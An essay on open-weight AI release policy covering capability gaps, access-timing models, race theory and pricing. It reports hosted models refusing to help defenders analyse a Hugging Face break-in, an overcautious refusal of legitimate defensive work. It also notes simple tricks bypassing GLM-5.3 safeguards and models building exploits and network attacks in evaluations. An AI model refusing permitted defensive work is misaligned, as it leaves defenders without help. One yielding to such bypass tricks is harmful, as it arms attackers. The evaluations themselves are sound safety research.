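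Proposals to pause AI development went further, but none is binding. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. The bill has not become law and would not bind Chinese companies. Rendall and colleagues also cite international plans, including the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* and a global convention that the philosopher William MacAskill proposed, but no government has adopted either.

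### Published models during a pause

Even if the United States and China agreed to stop training more powerful models, the models already published, some close to the frontier, would stay in circulation. Users could keep retraining them, connecting them to better tools and running more copies, mostly in places too small for inspectors to notice.

Published weights would also give anyone cheating on an agreement a head start. Suppose a secret project needs twelve months to build a forbidden model from scratch and inspectors need eight months to find and stop the project, so the agreement works. If a downloaded model saves six months, the project finishes two months before the inspectors can stop it. These figures are invented, but inspectors will have less time to catch a violation as published models improve.

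A hybrid regime would create its own problem during a pause in training, because open models would catch up with closed ones. If developers publish each model twelve months after deployment, and the pause lasts a year, every model deployed before the pause will be public by the end of it. Washington would probably want to suspend the releases, and countries that had planned around them would object.

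Closed weights make the limits of a pause easier to enforce, but they also make it harder to check how capable each side's models are when the pause begins. Neither government could be sure that the other side's developers weren't keeping a much stronger model private, so inspectors would have to look inside the companies as well as count their chips.

The two countries could agree to stop both training and publishing models, but the ban would have to start before anyone published a model dangerous enough to justify it.

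## How long a closed lead lasts and whom withholding delays

Withholding a model's weights delays other people only until they can get an equally good model elsewhere. Several groups estimated this delay in 2026 by comparing open models with older closed ones, and their estimates range from about three to eight months. None of them measured how long a particular army, criminal gang or hospital takes to get a working substitute. If attackers get one sooner than defenders, withholding a model can leave the defenders worse off.

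### The measured gap

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put Z.ai's GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model at hacking, four to seven months behind the closed frontier. The institute's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a gap of six to ten months.

The two ends of the newer range come from different tests. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on this test as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before it. AISI treats this second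 result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and no defenders were trying to stop the attack. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may slightly underrate them.

A model only a few months behind can be much less capable. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint test by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used the same simulated network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser, the best models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious kind of attack, about 20 times, while Kimi K3 never did. But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, so it can already break into small, poorly defended systems.

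The American agency found a longer gap across subjects. In May 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, using nine sets of tests in hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. On DeepSeek's own choice of tests, the gap was about two months. The agency had committed itself to its tests in advance and included some that aren't public, so its figure is probably the better one. It scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260, on a scale where 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5's odds were therefore higher by a factor of

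3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5.

Open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, according to an index that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compiles from many tests. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open model so far and found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The average gap rises to six months if the open model must have the higher score outright. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the general gap seems to have widened slightly while the British institute's hacking gap narrowed.

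Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared 17 sets of tests and found that open models trailed closed ones by eight to ten months on private tests and four to six months on public ones. The private results are more relevant here because a rival or a terrorist needs a model to work on new problems.

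More recently, Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, matches the best closed models of six to seven months earlier at hacking.

| Measurement | Open-weight models | Subject | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available each day | General index | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
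| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 3 months |

These figures don't show a clear trend, partly because the methods differ and partly because the gap depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. The best American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If Chinese weights disappeared, the gap would grow from about three months to about six.

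None of the estimates counts models that laboratories keep private, so the real lead may be longer.

### From a release date to a working substitute

A release date is the same for everyone, but actors can start using an equivalent model at different times. A state agency might steal a closed model's weights months before any open equivalent appears, while a small hospital might not be able to run the open equivalent until a year after its release. Commey therefore counts from when a particular actor can use a model good enough for a particular task. A model might be good enough to find flaws in software but useless for repairing them.

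A laboratory can lose its lead in several ways. Another laboratory may reach the same ability through its own research, or a rival may publish equally good weights. Spies or insiders may steal the weights. A competitor may also distil a hosted model by training on its answers. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's models. Kimi K3's weakness at hacking would fit the accusation, since a model trained this way learns little about subjects that the hosted model refuses to discuss.

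Closing one of these routes may gain less time than it seems to. Suppose a rival has four independent routes, each of which would take four years on average and is equally likely to succeed at any moment. The rates add, so the average wait for the first success is

1 / (¼ + ¼ + ¼ + ¼) = 1 year.

If the developer made theft of the weights impossible, a substitute would still arrive by one of the other three routes in 16 months on average, four months later than if theft were possible.

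The need for hardware delays some actors more than others. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill 2,800 gigabytes, the combined memory of 35 processors with 80 gigabytes each. Moonshot recommends a system of at least 64 processors, which a Chinese ministry can probably run itself but a small organisation can't.

Running costs are falling too. At list prices, one long attempt on the British institute's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheapest attempt also achieved the least, so short tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved give a fairer comparison. Those cost $12.50 each with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, about one forty-fifth as much. Actual costs may differ, because the institute didn't run the open models on their developers' own services.

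Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. If that is still true, the need for expensive hardware delays amateurs' access to any given level of AI ability by about a year.

### A model of who gets access first

Commey built a mathematical model to work out when these differences favour release. In it, a laboratory already has an AI model useful for both attack and defence, and chooses among four policies. Under controlled access, people can use the AI only through a service the laboratory runs. Under a defender-first window, selected defenders get the AI immediately, and the laboratory publishes the weights after a fixed time. Under the other two policies, the laboratory publishes the weights immediately, either with safeguards trained into the AI or with very few restrictions.

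When the developer withholds the weights, sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, look for a substitute. Defenders, a large and scattered group that includes the volunteers who maintain free software, do the same. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get.

Each search ends at a random time. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, the chance that it is still waiting after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*), and its average wait is 1/λ years. In the baseline, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits are 1.05 and 1.43 years. Commey chose these rates as illustrations, and nobody has measured the real ones.

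Commey then adds up the time that each group has the capability, giving less weight to later years. With a discount rate of ρ per year, a group that must find its own substitute gets

λ / (λ + ρ)

of the access it would have had if it had started with the AI. The baseline sets ρ at 0.35, so adversaries get 73 percent and defenders 67 percent. The fraction always rises with λ. Withholding therefore gives sophisticated adversaries more access than defenders exactly when they find substitutes faster.

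That condition is plausible when the adversary is a well-funded intelligence agency and the defender is a volunteer who maintains free software, but less so when the adversary is a criminal gang and the defender is a large bank. When defenders are faster, publication mainly helps adversaries. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries have a rate of 0.2 and defenders 1.5. After a year, publication has added e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.82 units of expected capability for adversaries and e^(−1.5) ≈ 0.22 for defenders, so adversaries gain nearly four times as much.

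Opportunistic attackers gain the most from published weights because they have hardly any other way to get the AI. Even if withholding the weights doesn't stop a foreign intelligence agency, it may still protect the public from thousands of less capable attackers.

### Safeguards that stopped a defender

Defenders can also lose time when a hosted model they already have access to refuses to help. In July 2026, closed models refused to analyse a break-in at Hugging Face. The team had records of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker and switched to its own copy of GLM-5.2, which also kept those records inside the company.

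The case isn't evidence that safeguards often hinder defenders, or that publishing more weights would have prevented the break-in. Commey notes that Hugging Face itself recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and having a tested model of one's own in reserve. A developer could also give identified emergency teams a mode with fewer refusals and log everything they do, which would solve much of the problem without publishing any weights.

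### The point at which release overtakes control

The faster sophisticated adversaries find substitutes, the less harm a developer prevents by withholding. In a simplified version of the model, where harm rises in proportion to capability, this produces a single threshold. Control is better while adversaries are slower than the threshold, and publication is better once they are faster:

λ* = ρ × θ / (1 − θ).

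To find θ, imagine that sophisticated adversaries could never get a substitute. Publication would then do more harm on balance than control, and θ is that net loss as a fraction of all the harm those adversaries could do if they had the AI from the start. If θ is 0.6, an invented figure, then

λ* = 0.35 × 0.6 / 0.4 ≈ 0.53,

which corresponds to an average wait of about 1.9 years. If adversaries usually needed less time than that, publication would be the better policy.

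The threshold is very sensitive to θ. If θ is 0.9, the threshold rises to 3.15, and publication is better only if adversaries need less than about four months. If θ is 1 or more, which could happen if amateurs would do enormous damage, control is better no matter how fast adversaries are. If publication is beneficial even when adversaries have no other source, θ is zero or negative and the developer should publish in any case.

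In the extreme case, an adversary already has a substitute, and keeping the weights private takes nothing away from it. The policy can then be justified only by the amateurs it stops or the permanent harm it avoids. China is close to this position for any capability its own companies' models already have, but it isn't in that position for the newest American models.

### How much a head start helps defenders

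A defender-first window tries to help defenders without arming attackers. It works only if the chosen defenders have their protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights become public. Suppose defenders finish at a rate of μ per year, adversaries find substitutes at λ, and the window lasts τ years. The chance of success is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The first part is the chance that defenders beat adversaries when there is no deadline. The second allows for the deadline. In Commey's example of a nearly useless window, defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5), adversaries need three months (λ = 4), and the window lasts one year:

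0.5 / 4.5 × (1 − e^(−4.5)) ≈ 0.111 × 0.989 ≈ 0.11.

The window succeeds only 11 percent of the time, and extending it forever would raise the chance only to 11.1 percent. A developer in this position should therefore help defenders work faster instead of giving them more time. In the baseline, defenders need less than five months on average (μ = 2.5), and a 1.72-year window succeeds about 72 percent of the time.

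Two events in 2026 resemble such windows. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Their head start lasted less than five months, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). By then, the open model GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks without human help, and simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so they have an interest in stressing the model's dangers.

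Z.ai also gave defenders some time by holding back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At Commey's baseline speeds, two weeks would be long enough about 9 percent of the time.

Users are protected from a flaw only once they install the repair, and publishing the repair can help attackers before then. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 a set of Firefox repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked backwards from them to build attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. A developer who plans a window should therefore include the time until most users have the update.

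### The baseline and the choice of bounds

Commey's full model compares all four policies, and harm in it can grow faster than capability. At the baseline, the best policy is a defender-first window of 1.72 years, with a welfare score of −1.067 in arbitrary units. Safeguarded open weights are a close second at −1.112, followed by controlled access at −1.459 and minimally restricted open weights at −1.955. Commey capped the window at two years and warns against reading the 1.72 years as a recommendation.

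The ranking changes with the assumptions. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, including the speed of each group, the amount of amateur misuse and the benefits of openness. Safeguarded open weights came first in 43.6 percent of them, the defender-first window in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent and minimally restricted weights in 6.8 percent. These percentages are shares of the combinations Commey chose to test, not the probability that each policy is best.

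To see how much that choice mattered, Commey repeated the exercise with narrower and wider ranges for every input.

| Best policy | Narrow ranges | Reference ranges | Wide ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | 7.7% | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 0.5% | 6.8% | 10.6% |
| Safeguarded open weights or a defender-first window | 91.8% | 74.9% | 57.1% |

With the wide ranges, safeguarded open weights are barely ahead of controlled access, 33.4 percent to 32.3 percent. Those ranges include cases in which openness has no benefits of its own and cases with much more misuse, so controlled access wins more often than it would with narrower ranges. Someone could favour either policy by choosing the ranges.

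How quickly sophisticated adversaries catch up matters less than the paper's title suggests. Controlled access wins in 25.3 percent of cases in the slowest quarter of the range for that speed and 12.9 percent in the fastest. Its share rises much more with amateur misuse, from 2.5 percent of cases in the lowest quarter to 38.2 percent in the highest. The benefits of openness also have a large effect. A government deciding whether to allow a release would therefore learn more from a good estimate of amateur misuse than from a better estimate of how quickly China can catch up.

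### Rival releases, races and war

The model assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, which fits late 2026 badly because both can download an AI model the day Moonshot or Z.ai publishes it. If such releases were everyone's main source of substitutes, neither group would gain a head start from searching, although the better-equipped group could still put the AI model to use sooner.

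Rival releases also weaken the best argument for control, which is that it limits misuse by amateurs. In Commey's model, controlled access holds amateur misuse to 4 percent of its level under unrestricted release for as long as the policy lasts. But that protection ends once another company openly releases an equivalent system, so the model overstates the benefit of control by a single developer.

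Commey's model includes neither a race between states nor the risk of nuclear war. The laboratory has already built its AI when the model begins, so nobody decides whether to spend more or skip safety tests because a rival is close behind. A rival state appears only as another sophisticated adversary looking for a substitute, and it can't threaten or attack the country that withholds the weights. An analyst could add the chance of nuclear war to a policy's expected harms, but would have to get that probability from another source.

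## Whether a smaller gap calms or intensifies a race

Publishing a model's weights makes second place less of a loss, but it also keeps more rivals close enough to win. In formal models of races, which effect is larger depends heavily on how hostile the rivals are and how much a small lead is worth. Few of these models mention open weights, so applying them to release policy is mostly inference.

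### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, everyone suffers a disaster.

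A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.5, the follower has 1.2, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, which gives it a score of 0.9. The follower could beat that by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, but then its AI would work only 30 percent of the time. If it lets the leader win, it can expect 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which is just as good, so it doesn't bother. If the leader were any more careful, the follower would compete. The chance of disaster is therefore 40 percent. In general,

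leader's safety = gap in capability / enmity,

up to a maximum of 1. Halving the gap to 0.15 would cut the leader's safety to 0.3 and raise the chance of disaster to 70 percent.

Although a smaller gap can make the leader less careful, an open release might also reduce enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing technology to reduce enmity, though they don't model how sharing affects the gap. In the earlier illustration, winning was worth 100, and publication raised the value of second place from 20 to 90. Enmity would then fall from 0.8 to 0.1, and the gap could shrink to an eighth of its size before the leader became less careful than before publication. If publication raised the value of second place only to 50, the gap could shrink only to five-eighths of its size before that happened.

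So openness calms this race if it reduces the harm from losing by a larger proportion than it reduces the gap. That seems plausible for two companies selling office software, but less plausible for two governments that each expect the other, if it wins, to use its next, unpublished model against them.

### What rivals know about each other

Rivals also learn something about a developer's abilities from a model it publishes. The table gives the chance of disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model when enmity is 1 and capabilities range from 0 to 2.

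| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

With two teams, knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows nothing about them can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result, but a leader that sees a rival close behind knows that it would. Extra teams increase the danger in all three rows, which counts against a policy that brings more developers near the frontier. But more teams can reduce the danger if teams know only their own capability and the range of capabilities is wide, because the winner is then more likely to be a capable team that felt no need to take risks.

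Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, find that public knowledge is often safer than this. Their two states make the same trade between safety and performance, but luck also affects who wins. If one state's score is ahead by *k*, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−*mk*)),

where e is the mathematical constant and *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62 percent chance of winning if *m* is 5 and an 88 percent chance if *m* is 20. Armstrong and colleagues in effect assume that *m* is infinite, so the higher score always wins.

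When capabilities are public knowledge, states that discover they are far apart compete less, because the one behind sees little point in taking risks, but states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main simulation, the calming effect is larger until *m* reaches about 6. Above that, the race is safer if each state knows only its own capability.

They illustrate this with Cold War cases. Most countries that could have built nuclear weapons, such as Argentina and Brazil, could see how far behind they were and chose not to race. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States that it had a close rival, and President Eisenhower gave the delayed American satellite programme a higher priority. South Africa built its bombs in secret and did not set off a race.

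Their missile example is less convincing. In the late 1950s the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States knew that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had only 4. It kept building anyway and had more than 1,000 by 1965, so it built nearly all of them after learning that it was ahead.

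How decisive a lead looks can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and secrecy and spending grew. AI could follow the same pattern. While nobody knows which research will pay off, publishing a good model may do little harm to safety. Once developers expect AI to automate its own research, a lead of a few weeks might look decisive, and news of a close rival would be much more dangerous.

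Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, give a different reason to favour openness about capabilities. In their model, two firms continuously choose how fast to advance, while the safe level of capability rises at a fixed rate. The firms find it harder to sustain a slow pace if they can hide new capabilities until deployment. This result probably differs from that of Armstrong and colleagues because the firms can respond when they see a rival speed up, whereas Armstrong's teams choose their safety level only once.

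Publishing weights would only partly help with this, because models still in training would stay hidden. A rule requiring developers to disclose what their internal models can do would fit Fudenberg and Koh's argument better, and developers wouldn't have to publish any weights.

### When a laggard gives up and when it gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) finds that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. In its model, two states gradually learn about a risky technology. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, and a disaster gives both −1.

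A simplified version of the laggard's choice shows what matters. Suppose the laggard is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it wins with probability *p* and causes a disaster with probability *d*. Deploying is then better for it if

*p* × *e* > *d* × (1 − *e*).

Let *d* be 10 percent. A hostile laggard (*e* = 0.9) with a 20 percent chance of winning will gamble, since 0.18 is more than 0.01. A less hostile one (*e* = 0.3) will not, since 0.06 is less than 0.07. If the hostile laggard is so far behind that it has only a 1 percent chance of winning, it gives up, since 0.009 is less than 0.01. These figures are invented, but in the full model too, a laggard is dangerous when it is hostile and has a realistic chance of winning.

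If that laggard catches up, it may become more careful, because it can now win with a version of the technology that it understands better. Stafford and colleagues compare the laggard to a runner who cuts across the track only when they can't win honestly.

In this model, a hybrid regime could be the most dangerous of the three if the rivals are very hostile. Publishing year-old AI models could turn a distant laggard that would have given up into a capable one that gambles. Prompt publication might let the same country catch up and make it more cautious, while a completely closed frontier might leave it too far behind to try. If the rivals are less hostile, the laggard holds back until it catches up, and a close race carries more risk.

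China is already only months behind the United States, so American open-weight releases are unlikely to be what makes it a serious competitor, though they might do that for other countries. Stafford and colleagues also warn that in a very open world, anyone with a temporary advantage has a reason to use it quickly. A state that knew its best model would be public in six months might feel the same pressure.

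A little evidence comes from an experiment with people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers in a race of at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more, but raised their risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

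In the experiment, players who were behind took more risks than players who were ahead. But this finding came from an exploratory analysis after the planned hypotheses had failed, and the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models (p = 0.048, versus p = 0.113 in the other). The experiment gives more support to the idea that one player's risk-taking encourages another's, since the opponent's last move was a stronger predictor and players tended to answer an unsafe choice with one of their own. Setbacks in the experiment hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

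### Publication that leaves nobody ahead

The strongest theoretical result in favour of openness comes from the economist Li Gan. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models laboratories that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. A laboratory that speeds up gains a better chance of the prize but counts only the harm to itself. It will accept another month's delay only if that lowers the total hazard by at least

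*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of what is at stake. With three laboratories and Gan's chosen values, this is 8.3 percent a month. If the laboratories set one pace together, only *r* matters, and the figure is 0.25 percent. The race through the most dangerous period then takes 69 months instead of 18.

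If every laboratory published its findings immediately, they would all slow to that 69-month pace without any agreement. None could get ahead, so there would be no prize for speed. Each laboratory's research would also move the whole industry forward, and the laboratory would weigh the full hazard against its own gain.

Actual open-weight releases are very different from this. Gan notes that they come after a delay, that laboratories keep some research private, and that findings also reach foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out. Weights help rivals less than findings do, so a laboratory that publishes its weights can still be ahead on its next model.

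Open weights could make this race faster if they help new laboratories reach the frontier. In Gan's baseline, two laboratories put 11 percent of their computing power into making AI more capable, three put in 50 percent, and four put in 95 percent, the most the model allows. These figures are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size, because Gan chose the value of *κ* so that three laboratories would put in exactly 50 percent, and took the 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

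### Why followers publish and leaders keep their models closed

So far openness has been something that happens to a race, but developers choose it, and they may do so to win. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, model that choice. A developer that opens its model makes some progress from outside contributions, such as bug fixes and easier recruitment, and its rivals make some progress by building on the model. Its payoff is

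its own progress − its best rival's progress.

The developer in last place has the most to gain from opening its model. Suppose it is 5 points behind the leader, and opening its model would add 1 point to its own progress and 0.2 to the leader's. Its deficit would then fall to 4.2 points. The leader gains little because it already knows most of what it could learn from the model. If the leader opened its own model, its rivals might learn a great deal.

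Partial release can suit a leader better than full release or none. In an example with invented numbers, the leader stands at 10, rival A at 7 and rival B at 5. Full release would add 1 to the leader, 0.5 to A and 4 to B, and these gains are proportional to the share released, as in the model.

| Share released | Leader | Rival A | Rival B | Leader's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
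| 4/7 | 10.57 | 7.29 | 7.29 | 3.29 |
| 1 | 11 | 7.5 | 9 | 2 |

At first the leader gains twice as much as A, its nearest rival, so its margin grows. B gains much faster than either but is too far behind to affect that margin. At a share of 4/7, B catches up with A. Beyond that point, B is the nearest rival and gains four times as much as the leader from each further release, so the leader's best policy is to stop at 4/7.

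A leader could therefore choose a hybrid regime purely to stay ahead. But the same release also leaves it with two rivals equally close behind instead of one, and a larger lead may not calm a race with more serious competitors. In practice, a leader would struggle to find the best share to release, because it would need to know how much each rival could learn from it. If rival A would gain more than the leader from any release, staying closed is best.

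Events fit the main prediction fairly well. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their best models closed, while Chinese developers with less computing power publish theirs. Meta published its best models when it was trying to catch up. According to *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026), Meta then joined the three leaders at the frontier with Muse Wonder and kept that model closed, and three days later it published the weights of a separate model, Muse Spark Open. China's draft export controls, which came as its developers neared the frontier, also fit.

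But other explanations, such as China's shortage of chips, fit the same facts. Alibaba's brief turn away from open weights is also hard to explain by its position in the race alone. Companies also have interests outside the race. In *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短*, an article on a Chinese technology site, 心怡 (2026) points out that Nvidia and Microsoft sell chips and cloud services, so cheap models bring them more business. Both were original signatories of July's open letter in favour of open weights. OpenAI joined a day later, after people noticed its absence. A payoff based only on scientific progress can't explain any of this.

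### Cheap open models and frontier spending

Open models might also slow the race by making it unprofitable. Suppose a closed model costs $1.5 billion to train and earns $300 million a month until an equivalent open model appears, then nothing. If the open model appears after eight months, the developer makes a $900 million profit. If it appears after four, the developer would lose $300 million, so it might not train the model.

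But with a shorter lead, caution also takes a larger share of the developer's profit. An extra month of safety tests costs it $300 million if its rivals keep working. That is a third of its profit when the lead is eight months, and all of it when the lead is six. Commercial pressure could therefore make developers hurry well before it made them stop.

Cheaper models put pressure on prices in 2026. *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026) lists the price of about 750,000 words of output as $50 from Anthropic's Fable, $15 from Kimi K3, $4.40 from GLM-5.2 and 87 cents from DeepSeek's V4-Pro. *开源模型逼AI巨头打补贴战，OpenAI和Anthropic高估值承压* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, describes companies that give routine work to cheap models and save the best ones for hard problems. The legal software firm Harvey, for example, tries GLM-5.2 first and uses Fable 5 only when GLM-5.2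 gets stuck. Model companies have responded by offering free usage, worth about $1.6 million for one customer.

Liu (2026) reports in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* that OpenAI planned to cut the prices of two GPT-5.6 models, one by 80 percent and the other by 20 percent, and that Anthropic dropped a planned price increase for Sonnet 5. Patience argues that open models can limit what other developers charge without winning much of the market. *AI could end up too cheap to control* (2026) suggests that frontier AI could become a low-margin business.

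Daniel Francis runs an AI company that serves police forces. Writing about national security, Francis (2026) argues that Chinese open weights could destroy American laboratories' incentive to develop new models, because a company that hosts a free model has no training costs to recover. He concedes that this may not happen, since the laboratories are still very well funded and customers may prefer American models even at a higher price.

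There is much less evidence of a fall in frontier investment than of a fall in prices. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) cites plans by the four largest US cloud providers to spend about $325 billion in 2025, and forecasts of more than $500 billion for 2026. Those forecasts date from 2025, before Kimi K3, so they don't show how investors reacted to it. Later evidence comes from Anthropic's share offering in November 2026, which raised about $81 billion according to the Associated Press. Reports that cheap Chinese models put the offering at risk had been available to buyers for four months. Patience notes, however, that Anthropic's revenue growth had slowed before the offering, although it was still fast.

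Zhang and colleagues also measured how quickly a model loses its share of revenue, using weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can switch models easily. The typical frontier model lost half its share within twelve weeks of its launch period and about 96 percent within a year. Newer models from rival companies took four-fifths of the lost share, and price competition accounted for almost none of the loss. The rivals include both closed and open developers, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of open weights, but it does suggest that AI developers fear a better model more than a cheaper one.

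The market was growing so fast that a typical frontier model still on sale after a year earned only about 8 percent less than at the start, despite its tiny share. A developer that keeps releasing better models can therefore do very well, while one that pauses for twelve weeks may lose half its newest model's share. OpenRouter's customers switch more readily than large companies with long contracts, so the penalty for pausing is probably smaller elsewhere.

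On this evidence, competition from open models had not cut frontier investment by late 2026, and it probably made developers hurry. That could change if growth slows or open models match the best closed ones on hard tasks. Pressure from open models might also ease, because Chinese developers need income too. 心怡 reports that Zhipu raised its prices by 67 to 100 percent in February, and that Kimi K3 costs the same as Anthropic's standard Sonnet service.

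If private investment fell, the race might not slow for long. Francis wants Washington to guarantee or pay for training runs, keep the full models for the government and its partners, and sell weaker versions to the public. If Washington did this, competition from open models would have helped turn a commercial race into a military one, and fewer outsiders would be able to see how it was going.

### Politics, secrecy and shared safety knowledge

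Race models usually treat a country or company as a single player with one goal, but American policy in 2026 came from officials, companies and voters who wanted different things. 心怡 describes how OpenAI and Anthropic warned Washington about Chinese open models in July, while nearly 200 start-ups asked President Trump not to block them. A smaller gap could alarm voters and lead a government to spend more, or convince them that the race is pointless and lead it to spend less. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for different kinds of regime, but only by assuming that a disaster matters more to democracies.

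Military secrecy makes the gap hard to measure. In the models of the race, a state knows its rival's capability exactly, knows only the range it falls in, or learns of it after a fixed delay. A real government has to guess about its rival's unpublished AI models. If an open Chinese model comes close to the American frontier, officials in Washington might conclude that China's secret models are better still. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that racing encourages secrecy, so the guesses may get worse as the race speeds up.

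The models are also poorly suited to studying safety knowledge that spreads along with weights. Armstrong and colleagues assume that more safety always means less speed, so a team in their model can't learn to take the same precautions with less delay. But if a developer published its weights together with good safeguards and the tests supporting them, its rivals might take more care without falling behind. Mladenovic and colleagues leave safety out and count only scientific progress.

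In Stafford and colleagues' model, making a technology safer can backfire. In one example with low enmity, both states hold back from using their most powerful version when each attempt carries more than about a 20 percent risk of disaster. If better safety methods cut that risk to 16 percent, both states use it, and the overall chance of disaster rises. Very hostile states may use it even at the higher risk, and then any improvement in safety helps. Gan finds a milder version of this effect. Laboratories that learn more from their safety research race faster, which offsets about a quarter to a third of the benefit.

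A developer that wants to share safety methods with a rival would therefore do best to share ones that greatly improve safety. Small improvements are most likely to backfire between rivals who are still cautious. The United States and China may be in that position if, as some critics of racing believe, China has not yet decided to race.

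## Whether release policy changes the risk of nuclear war

None of these race models includes war. AI rivalry could still lead to the use of a nuclear weapon through a preventive attack, a state's fear for its nuclear forces, a conventional war (perhaps over Taiwan), or rushed decisions in a crisis. AI could also help more states build nuclear weapons.

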